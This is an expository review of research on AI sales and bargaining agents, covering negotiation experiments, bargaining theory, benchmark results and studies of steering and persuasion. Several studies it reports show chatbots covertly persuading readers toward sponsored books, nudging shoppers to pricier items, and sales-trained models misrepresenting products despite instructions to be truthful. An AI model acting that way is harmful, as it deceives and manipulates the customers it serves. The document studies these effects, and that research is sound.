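Human negotiators gave better terms to a tougher chatbot in three experiments by Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*. Participants played suppliers, and a chatbot built on ChatGPT played the buyer. Two experiments used business students in a laboratory, and the third used professional negotiators online. The chatbot got a bigger discount and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when its instructions were competitive rather than collaborative. But suppliers trusted the collaborative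 chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again.

The suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more but did not offer it a lower price. With the competitive chatbot, their language became more similar to the chatbot's, which Herold and colleagues take to mean that the suppliers became more insistent and intimidating themselves. Telling a chatbot to be competitive presumably also makes it push harder on price, so the comparison doesn't test tone alone. A firm that uses the collaborative chatbot might also earn back what it loses on the first contract if it expects to deal with the supplier for years.

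The used-clothes experiment suggests something similar. The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and Schanke and colleagues varied the offer at random, usually by less than a dollar. With the plain chatbot, the size of the offer made no clear difference to whether customers sold. When the chatbot had all three humanlike features, each extra dollar per item raised the chance of a sale by about 15 percentage points. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but it again depends on the 40 or so people who saw all three features.

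Schanke and colleagues think that when an offer seems to come from a person, people start to judge whether it is fair or to think like negotiators. If the same applies when a chatbot is selling, a friendly agent would close more sales at a reasonable price but lose more customers by overcharging. A shop could then profit from the friendliness without being able to charge more.

A larger experiment did find that friendliness increased people's interest in buying. *Friend vs. Sales Assistant*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes a study with the University of Braunschweig in which 1,000 people in Germany watched a short video of a chatbot discussing a raincoat. Half saw a "shopping companion" that talked like a supportive friend and focused on the customer's price and color preferences. The others saw a uniformed store representative that mentioned limited stock and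 pushed for a purchase.

People who saw the friend-like chatbot said they were more likely to buy the raincoat, found the chatbot more convenient and rated its service higher. But its score for trust and connection was not significantly higher, so rapport may not explain the difference. People may have just disliked the sales pressure. Participants also watched someone else's conversation and had no raincoat to buy. The study asked what they would pay to use the chatbot, which is different from what they would pay for the coat.

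### How people bargain with a machine

Buyers may treat even a friendly AI seller differently from a person. Fu and colleagues had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points in each of ten rounds with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two sides took turns making offers, with at most three per round, and the points lost value after each rejection. The AI's points were worth nothing to anyone in one version and could become part of a participant's pay in another.

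| | Human opponent | AI, points worthless | AI, points may pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |

People offered less to an AI than to a person, even when someone might receive the AI's earnings. But they were much more willing to accept a poor offer from the AI when its earnings could go to a person. A commercial sales agent always earns money for someone, so the last column is the closest to a real purchase. It suggests that buyers would open with a lower bid against an AI, then give in fairly easily.

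This may not apply to shops, for two reasons. The person who might benefit was another participant, and buyers may feel less generous toward a retailer. Participants were also told only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, not explicitly that another person could benefit, so some may have accepted poor offers because they mistakenly believed this would raise their own pay.

Fu and colleagues also review earlier studies, which found mixed results on whether people are tougher on machines than on other people. Erlei and others found in 2022 that many people would give up money to face a human opponent instead of an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and others, people rejected bad offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. But Shen and Jin found in 2024 that consumers, especially those from poorer backgrounds, adjusted their counteroffers less when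 bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. If shoppers assume that an AI has worked out the correct price, a seller may gain more from an agent that seems knowledgeable than from one that seems friendly.

Buyers may also be less inclined to return an agent's friendliness when they know it is an AI. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, compared human and AI contact in an experiment with 3,514 people from eleven European countries. Participants saw the human contact as fairer and more likely to make people reciprocate, and the AI contact as more efficient. Two of the three authors work for a debt-collection company. Owing money is also very different from shopping, but reciprocity is one way rapport could lead a buyer to concede.

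### Telling customers that the seller is a machine

The best-known test of how sales change when a chatbot discloses that it is one predates today's chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

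The effect may well be smaller now. Luo and colleagues found that customers with previous experience of AI reacted less strongly, and far more people have that experience today. In the Osaka experiment, where 86% of participants said they regularly used ChatGPT, people accepted poor offers from a declared AI as often as from a person. But that was a laboratory game in which participants knew from the start that they were playing against an AI, and people may be more annoyed by a caller who turns out to be a machine.

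Disclosing that a conversation partner is an AI seems to affect how close people feel to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports that AI created more closeness than human partners, but only when the researchers labeled the AI as human. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes the work as two online studies and calls for safeguards against misuse.

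Those conversations were about emotional subjects, and nobody was trying to sell anything. If shoppers react the same way, requiring sellers to disclose that the agent is a machine would make a friendly agent less appealing. The effect on prices is harder to predict, because Luo and colleagues measured whether customers bought, and a buyer who feels less close to the seller could bargain harder or leave.

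## How well do AI sellers turn what they learn into a higher price?

In tests against other AI models, the best AI sellers captured most of the gains from trade, partly because the AI buyers gave in more easily than careful buyers would. Many general-purpose models captured much less as sellers. Tests with human customers mostly measure sales and do not show that an AI seller gets a higher price for the same good.

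### When both sides hide their limits

Bargaining can fail even when a deal would leave both sides better off. In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed a simple case. The buyer's value, v, and the seller's cost, c, are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own number. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

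Both sides have a reason to shade their prices. A buyer who bids below v might lose the deal but pays less if it goes through, and a seller who asks for more than c takes the same kind of gamble. The best-known solution is a linear equilibrium, a pair of straight-line rules that neither side can improve on while the other sticks to its own:

- The buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.
- The seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4.

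On a scale of $0 to $100, the bid reaches the asking price only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. A seller whose chair costs $40 asks for $51.67. A buyer who values it at $90 bids $68.33, and they trade at $60. A buyer who values it at $60 bids $48.33, so there is no sale, although one would have created $20 of gains. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals go through, but the deals that fail are the ones with the smallest gains, so the two sides still realize 84% of the possible gains.

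Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that better rules cannot remove this problem. If the two limits are private and independent, and either might be the higher, no method of bargaining can complete every worthwhile deal while leaving both sides willing to take part, giving neither a reason to misstate its limit, and needing no outside money. Negotiating skill does not change this while the limits stay private, but a seller who works out the buyer's limit from the conversation can get around the theorem.

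### Hold firm or haggle?

John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1983 that starting high and coming down is usually a mistake for a seller who doesn't know the most a buyer will pay but can commit to a price.

The software from the earlier example, which buyers are equally likely to value at $10, $20 or $30, shows why. The best firm price, $20, earns an average of $13.33 per buyer. Suppose the seller instead opens at $25 and, if the buyer refuses, comes down to $20 half of the time and ends the talks the other half. A $30 buyer gains $5 by accepting $25. Refusing gives a 50% chance of gaining $10, which is also worth $5 on average, so the seller can't open higher than $25. The seller now makes $5 more from each $30 buyer but sells to only half of the $20 buyers, and the average falls to $11.67. Coming down more often would save some of those lost sales, but the $30 buyers would then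 refuse $25 and wait for $20.

Riley and Zeckhauser proved that no haggling scheme beats the best firm price under these conditions. Haggling gets some buyers to pay more than others, but buyers also learn to refuse offers. The proof assumes that buyers understand what the seller is doing. If buyers simply accepted the first price within their limit, the seller could achieve perfect price discrimination by asking for $30, then $20, then $10, and would earn $20 on average.

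A seller who cannot commit to a firm price earns less than one who can. Once the $20 and $30 buyers have bought at $20, only $10 buyers remain, and the seller is tempted to offer them $10. The other buyers expect this, so they wait. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that if buyers are patient and the seller can change the price quickly, the price falls almost at once to what the least keen buyer would pay. Later theorists proved this claim, known as the Coase conjecture, for cases like this one, where the seller ends up with $10 per buyer.

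### What an AI seller changes

Haggling used to take up a salesperson's time, so there was good reason not to do it over a $20 item. AI makes it much cheaper. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) put the cost of an AI sales conversation at 1.8% of the cost of one with human chat staff. But cheap haggling also makes it easier for buyers to wait for a better offer. If the next offer arrives in seconds, a buyer loses very little by refusing this one, and Coase expected sellers to lose their power over price under those conditions.

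Software could also help the seller commit to a minimum price, because a program can keep refusing lower offers without getting tired or embarrassed. But this only works if buyers believe the price won't drop. They may doubt it because they can't read the program, the merchant can change it at any time, and a shopper can often close the chat and try again. A merchant who wants to hold firm can also post a fixed price instead of using a haggling agent.

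The stronger argument for an AI seller is that it learns about the buyer before naming a price. In Riley and Zeckhauser's analysis, the seller learns about a buyer only from refusals. If a buyer tells a sales agent "I need it tonight", the agent can set a firm price for that buyer. In the software example, hints like this raised the seller's profit without any haggling.

### High opening offers and measured concessions

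Early tests, such as NegotiationArena in 2024, found that language models tended to bargain in much the same way whatever the situation. Later models differ more. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* tested five models from 2025 on bargaining over second-hand and Amazon goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, a deal could benefit both sides. For the other 200, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit. The seller opened, and the two sides had up to ten rounds. The table covers the 400 items for which a deal was possible.

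| Seller | Share of gains in completed deals | Deals closed | Share of gains overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | about 92% | 45.7% |

On average, o3 opened at three times its cost, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. Each round, o3 then gave up 55% of its remaining margin, faster than any other seller. For a chair that cost $40, it would ask for about $122, then $77, then $57. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly and lost more deals. The instructions had advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so o3 was using a tactic it had been given, but it used it better than the others.

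A seller's share of the gains also depended on the buyer. As a seller, o3 took 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the quickest buyer to concede, and 68% against another copy of itself. Some sellers also accepted deals they should have refused. When no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of cases.

The researchers describe o3's method as price discrimination through haggling and cite a paper by Riley and Zeckhauser that only partly supports them. The paper treats haggling as a way to charge buyers different prices, but it concludes that a seller who can commit to a firm price should not haggle. The experiment also had no firm-price seller to compare with o3.

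Haggling can be roughly compared with a firm price because, whenever a deal was possible, the buyer's limit was equally likely to be anywhere between the seller's cost and a ceiling. A firm price set a fraction x of the way from the cost to the ceiling would score −x ln x in the last column of the table, which is never more than 37%. Haggling could not have beaten 37% either if the buyers had foreseen the seller's concessions and responded in their own best interest. All five sellers scored above 37%. The results therefore show that haggling earns more than a firm price against buyers who haggle badly, which is consistent with Riley and Zeckhauser.

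Training smaller models to bargain was harder. The researchers first had two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 imitate negotiations by a stronger model, then rewarded them for their results against GPT-4.1. Imitation raised their share of the gains by at least 15 percentage points in every test, but the larger version conceded so little as a seller that it reached a deal in only 49% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1, down from 97%. The reward stage raised that rate to 99% but lowered the model's share of the gains to 40%, almost exactly what it had been before training. The profit part of the reward was zero whether a model walked away from a bad deal or sold at a loss, so the models learned to close deals.

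### Do language models give in too easily?

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different reward. Their seller has one item and three possible buyers, each in a private chat, and can send only seven messages in total. It has to find the buyer willing to pay the most and still have enough messages left to bargain. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a reward equal to its profit as a share of the profit from selling at list price. For example, if an item costs $20 and lists for $40, a sale at $35 earns $15 of the $20 list-price profit and scores 0.75. No sale scored zero, and breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost, scored −1.

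The model first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals, and only then to raise its prices. In one test, it was selling a stroller accessory that cost $18.75 and listed for $34.99. Before training, the model talked to one buyer and accepted $19.00. After training, it quoted the list price to all three buyers and waited. One buyer, whose limit was $38.37, raised their offer from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the model accepted.

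The main test used 128 products that were not in the training data. The researchers replaced every buyer's opening bid with a low one so that the bids would reveal little. A second test had nine messages and used five buyers with real opening bids and more varied limits. The table compares the trained model with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting, the strongest of the 12 other sellers in both tests.

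| | Trained Qwen3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Three buyers, disguised opening bids** | | |
| Deals closed | 83% | 68% |
| Share of list-price margin, per deal | 70% | 18% |
| Deals that went to the buyer with the highest limit | 99.5% | 38% |
| **Five buyers, real opening bids** | | |
| Deals closed | 71% | 95% |
| Share of list-price margin, per deal | 77% | 42% |
| Deals that went to the buyer with the highest limit | 71% | 47% |

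Liu and colleagues blame the general models' agreeableness. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings, which favor polite and cooperative answers, so the models may concede when they should hold out. The second test fits this explanation, since GPT-5.1 closed nearly every deal but at low prices. The first test fits less well. A seller that was merely too agreeable should have closed more deals than the trained model, but GPT-5.1 closed fewer. It contacted almost all of the buyers but picked the best one barely more often than chance, so a large part of its trouble was in judging buyers. The study did not compare models with and without the training that supposedly makes them agreeable.

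Much of the trained model's lead also depended on the disguised bids. With real opening bids, the highest bid came from the buyer with the highest limit 64% of the time, so sellers could do fairly well by following it. The trained model had also practiced against the same AI buyer it faced in the first test, which gave it another advantage. The second test used versions of that buyer from different points in its training, so the opponents were not very different.

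The lead was smaller again in a follow-up with newer models. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the seller three similar products and three buyers who would each buy at most one. The trained model earned 42.5% of the total list-price margin, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 31.5% for GPT-5.4. It earned more than GPT-5.4 even though it sold only 65% of the items and GPT-5.4 sold 78%. In one conversation, the trained model sold a video recorder for $140 to a buyer whose limit was $147.60, but the buyer had offered $140 as soon as the seller asked for $160.

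These percentages are not shares of what the buyers were willing to pay. Buyers' limits ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price, so no seller could have earned the full margin from all of them. The scoring also gave no credit for selling above the list price.

The most extreme case of settling early is in *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026). The seller has up to five turns to sell a package of options for a Mercedes sedan to a simulated buyer, and can see the buyer's age band, income band, household type and intended use of the car. The buyers follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Lei ran 7,500 negotiations for each of five sellers, three of them language models and two of them simple programs. One program made random offers. The other, the concession rule, opened at 2.2 times the list price of the options and came down steadily to 1.1 times.

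| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | $4,514 |

The language models nearly always finished in the first round, without testing whether the buyer would have paid more. A longer prompt with more explanation lowered DeepSeek's profit to $4,143. Turning on reasoning mode in a larger DeepSeek model did not lead to any real bargaining either, in a small run of 100 negotiations.

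The gap in profit is less serious than it looks. If the options in each package are drawn evenly from Lei's catalog, an average package lists for about $13,700 and costs the seller half of that. Selling every package at list price would earn an average of about $6,850, almost what DeepSeek earned. The concession rule earned more because the simulated buyers would often pay around twice the list price. Few real customers would pay double, since they can look up the list price on the manufacturer's website. The language models did fail to probe, but a dealer who sold at list price to 99% of customers would probably be satisfied.

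Giving in early is also different from being friendly. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), six language models sold to one another in simulated shops. The friendly and assertive models sold more than passive ones such as GPT-5.4.

### Patience written into the prompt

A seller's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a wholesale contract. The seller and a retailer had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand would be high or low. The prompts gave each agent a discount factor, which is the share of its profit it keeps after each round of delay. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% per round, and one with a factor of 0.4 loses 60%.

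Bargaining theory predicts that a more patient seller gets a larger share of the gains from a trade. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the two sides take turns making offers and know each other's preferences. Each side's patience is measured by a discount factor, where 0.9 means that a gain loses 10% of its value with each round of delay. If both sides have a factor of 0.9, a seller who makes the first offer gets 53% of the gains. If the buyer's factor drops to 0.4, the seller gets 94%. Liang and Xu found that, of the variation in how agents split the gains that came from factors the experiment deliberately changed, patience settings explained 90%. Model capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer explained the other 10%.

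A firm can therefore make its agent more patient than the firm itself is by changing a number in the prompt. It is less clear that this would work on shoppers. In the experiment, each agent was told how patient the other was and had no reason to doubt it. A shopper doesn't see the seller's prompt and has little reason to believe a chatbot that says it can wait.

The sellers' share of the gains also varied by the model's maker. When models bargained against copies of themselves, sellers kept an average of 60% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 30% with Alibaba's. Conversation helped sellers with some models and hurt them with others. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, but the same change helped sellers with Google's two stronger models.

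The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. This is another reason to have ordinary software check a price before an agent agrees to it.

### Selling to people

All the buyers in the tests above were software. Human buyers get bored, remember last week's price, compare shops and sometimes refuse an offer because it annoys them. In the procurement experiments described earlier, a competitive chatbot got better terms from human suppliers, but it was the buyer. Liang and Xu cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which AI suppliers bargained with human retailers. The AI suppliers bargained much as human ones do, but they needed to be given a minimum acceptable profit to keep their behavior stable.

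Kong and colleagues report that Xianyu's agent, which haggles with real buyers, helps sellers make more deals. But they publish no figures on deals closed or prices obtained in those negotiations, which ought to be the best source of evidence. Their numbers come from test dialogues, in which GPT-4o judged whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price.

In those dialogues, the full system closed 69% of deals, up from 55% for a plain language model. The average price score also rose from 0.05 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the seller's minimum and 1 is the listed price, but the average price was still much closer to the minimum. (The paper describes a higher score as better for the buyer, but its formula shows the opposite.) Most of the improvement came from the price extractor, which works out what the buyer has offered. Adding it alone raised the deal rate to 68% and the price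 score to 0.15.

Another marketplace test measured real sales, but the AI only suggested prices for sellers to list. *LLP* (2025) reports a ten-day randomized comparison with an older pricing tool. The share of sellers who accepted the suggested price unchanged rose from 6% to 17%. The total value of sales rose by 0.7%, and the rate at which clicks turned into purchases by 1.4%. Purchases seem to have grown at least as much as sales value, so the test shows no sign that buyers paid more per item.

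Tannenbaum, who works for the company that makes the sales agent Javo, ran the largest trial with real customers. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or an agent based on a leading general-purpose model. On some sites, human chat staff served a fourth group. The company had trained Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations, favoring replies that came before a purchase or a step toward one.

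Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%). Among visitors who used the chat, it turned 22% more into customers than the general-purpose agent did, and did about as well as the human staff. Tannenbaum also cites a 2025 study by Fang and others in which a chatbot raised sales on an international retail platform by 16%, mainly because more shoppers bought something.

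Neither result comes from charging more for the same good, because Javo could offer only the prices and discounts that each website had approved, and a filter checked every price before the customer saw it. The extra revenue had to come from more orders, larger orders or more expensive products. A shop can profit from an agent in all of these ways without the agent learning the most a customer would pay.

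## Can a sales agent raise what the buyer is willing to pay?

Sales agents can get more people to buy at a given price and strongly influence which product people choose. It is unknown how much they raise the most that someone would pay for the same product. Researchers could find out by measuring the highest price that shoppers would accept after talking with an agent and comparing it with the highest price that similar shoppers would accept without talking to one. None of the experiments below did this, although one included a rough test at a single price of $1.

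### Information, steering and persuasion

True information can raise what a buyer is willing to pay. Suppose a phone charger is worth $20 to a shopper if it fits their phone and nothing if it doesn't. A shopper who thinks the chances are even would pay at most $10, so they won't buy it for $15. If an agent truthfully says it fits, the shopper will pay up to $20, so they buy it for $15 and are $5 better off. If the agent says it doesn't fit, the shop loses nothing, because the shopper wasn't going to buy it anyway.

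At $8, the same shopper would have bought the charger without asking. An honest agent would lose that sale half the time, and an agent that always said yes would sell more. Whether honesty increases sales therefore depends on the price.

Steering means directing the shopper to a different product. If a $15 charger and an $18 charger fit equally well and the agent mentions only the $18 one, the shopper spends $3 more but would still pay at most $20 for either. Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, raises that $20 limit without giving the shopper a better reason to pay more. For example, an agent might flatter the shopper, call the charger "premium" or falsely claim that it makes batteries last longer.

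Discovering the most a buyer will pay is different from raising it, because discovery only helps the seller take more of the gains from trade. True information can increase those gains. It is harder to say whether persuasion does, and the answer matters for economics, consumer law and developers' rules on manipulation.

### Which valuation should count?

When a conversation changes a buyer's willingness to pay, it is unclear how to calculate consumer surplus. Suppose a buyer arrives willing to pay $80 for a chair, talks with an agent, becomes willing to pay $110 and buys the chair for $100. The buyer then learns that the agent had instructions to talk up this chair, and decides it was worth only $85.

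| Valuation used | Amount | Surplus at a price of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | $80 | −$20 |
| After the conversation | $110 | $10 |
| Once told of the influence | $85 | −$15 |

The first yardstick doesn't count true information as a benefit, so the shopper who learned that the charger fits and paid $15 for it lost $5. The second counts all successful persuasion as a benefit, even if the agent lied. The third seems the most promising, because a fact should still matter to the buyer after they learn why the agent mentioned it, while a trick should not. However, people who feel manipulated may undervalue a product that suits them well. Another check is how buyers feel after using the product, which researchers sometimes estimate from returns and reviews.

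In a 1978 analysis of advertising, the economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed that if advertising raises the price, a firm with market power advertises too much, whether judged by what people want before or after seeing the advertisements. The firm keeps advertising until another dollar spent brings in only a dollar of extra revenue. But some of that revenue comes from customers paying more for what they were already buying, which is a loss to them and not a gain for society. The argument doesn't apply if the price stays the same, as it did in the experiments below that involved human shoppers.

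### Choosing a sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested steering on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose one Kindle book to receive from a catalog of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. The system randomly made a fifth of the books that each person saw "sponsored". There were five versions of the shop:

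- Search. Sponsored books appeared at the top of the results.
- Chat with placement. An AI assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- Chat with persuasion. The assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Persuasion with labels. Participants also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
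- Concealed persuasion. The assistant had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each assistant ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the results did not differ significantly between models. Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favored. They also chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after the researchers told them about the sponsored books.

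| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

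People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Instructing a chatbot to persuade made a big difference to how often people picked sponsored books, while replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself.

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias. It was low mainly because few people noticed anything. In the ordinary persuasion version, only 22% reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Concealment made the persuasion harder to notice but less effective.

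Software may be better than people at spotting sales tactics. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) used GPT-4 to sort simulated chats by whether the chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one unprompted or recommended nothing. Given one example of each, GPT-4 was right 86% of the time. This task is easier than judging whether a requested recommendation is biased.

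People who saw labels chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often than people who didn't. That difference could be chance, but the data would also fit a reduction of about 12 points. The labeled group took part about three weeks after the unlabeled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. More than half of the people who had a warning and saw labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't consider them when judging the chatbot's arguments.

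The chatbots could make a sponsored book more attractive or make the others less so. In the ordinary persuasion version, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and linked it to the reader's tastes far more often. They also added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were the most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choice, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. Demonstrably false praise was rare, so a check for false statements would miss most of what the chatbots did.

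Noticing the influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had GPT-4 steer people toward one of two products in hypothetical purchases. Reversing the direction of the steering changed the share choosing a given product by 45 percentage points among people who hadn't noticed the steering and by 30 points among those who had.

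An agent can also steer a buyer's choice through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 cases with simulated shoppers. A language model choosing for the shopper picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after a question targeted to favor that product. The targeted question made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none. A human shopper might find this hard to notice, because every answer and every product description could be true.

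### Did the persuaded readers value their books more?

Salvi and colleagues came closest to measuring willingness to pay with the $1 offer. Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book instead of taking the money, with no significant differences between the five versions. Persuasion therefore made no clear difference to the share of people who valued their chosen book at more than $1. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, since those it persuaded were as attached to their books as anyone else.

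The participants weren't very attached to the books, though. About two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book that typically sold for about $7, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2 instead. People who don't much care which product they get are probably easier to steer. Someone buying a laptop or a sofa might resist more.

The second $1 choice applies the third yardstick, which is how much buyers value the product after being told of the influence. The drop of about 5 points means that roughly one in seven people who had kept a book they were persuaded to choose changed their minds. The drop was just as large in the labeled version, even though those participants already knew that the chatbot was promoting some books. They may have been reacting to the researchers' description of the experiment as a study of manipulation.

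The experiment measured which book people chose, not what they would pay for it. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the researchers didn't vary the prices. The sponsored books were selected at random and were no more expensive on average than the others. The result is most relevant to a shop that earns a fee or a higher margin on certain products.

### Spending real money

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal tested whether AI advice makes people spend more. They gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The other groups got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items within the budget.

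People who used the AI assistants spent more than those who used search. The difference was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average. The items bought had about the same Amazon user ratings in every group, so Zac and Gal conclude that people paid more without getting better quality.

That null result on quality is weak evidence. With about 66 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. User ratings also partly reflect price, because a reviewer may give a €9 T-shirt five stars for being good value. A better test would have other people examine the clothes without knowing their prices.

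Zac and Gal think the extra spending came mainly from the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favor best sellers, whereas the assistants favored well-known brands, which often cost more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language and urged one shopper looking for a black T-shirt to "invest just a bit more". Greater trust can't explain the spending, since people trusted the assistants less than search. This looks more like steering than persuasion, but the spending would look the same if the chatbot had convinced shoppers that a brand was worth an extra euro.

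### Better answers at fixed prices

The 16% rise in sales that Tannenbaum cites comes from a randomized experiment on a large international shopping platform, where prices were the same for everyone. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and six other uses of AI on the platform. One of the five researchers worked for the platform, and two consulted for it.

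In September and October 2023, about 44,600 customers asked a question before deciding whether to buy. Two-thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, from about $1.68 to $1.95 per customer. About 7.3% of customers who got the chatbot bought something, compared with about 6.0% of those who got the message, but average spending per buyer did not differ significantly.

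Since prices were fixed, the chatbot must have either made buying easier or raised some customers' willingness to pay above the price. A customer who would have paid at most $12 for a $15 charger might now pay up to $16, or $20. The sales figures don't show how far the customer's limit rose, or whether the customer had a good reason to raise it.

Better information probably explains much of the gain, because customers in both groups had asked a question but only one group got an answer. Spending per buyer did not rise significantly. It should have risen if the chatbot had mainly steered people to expensive products, unless the extra buyers chose cheap items and lowered the average. Product returns did not rise significantly either. The share of four- and five-star reviews rose by 4.5%, but this was only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

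Two of the other experiments on the platform also support this explanation. In the first, AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1% overall. Sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original descriptions had fewer than 50 words, but did not rise significantly for products with longer ones. If polished writing were enough to increase sales, both groups should have gained. In the second experiment, AI translated shoppers' search terms from Arabic, Japanese and Polish more accurately, and sales rose by 2.9%. The tool sent shoppers no messages, so it had no opportunity to persuade them.

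The automatic message may have put some customers off, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. But in a separate comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human staff, but this difference was also only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

Fang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of informing shoppers from that of persuading them, and the platform did not let them read the chats. Less experienced shoppers responded most to the AI tools in general. These shoppers have more to learn about the products, but they may also be easier to persuade. The researchers also warn that higher sales could reflect distorted choices. Returns are an imperfect check on this, since many people will keep a disappointing $10 purchase.

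### What training for sales does to honesty

A company can use its sales records to train its agent. Javo's maker does something similar when it favors replies that came before a purchase. Such training would reward an agent for saying that the $8 charger fits every phone.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. The models wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught them to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new pitches for misrepresentation by comparing them with the original product descriptions.

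| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, imitation and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, imitation and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention that material. The models made these errors despite instructions to be truthful. The better sales results also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

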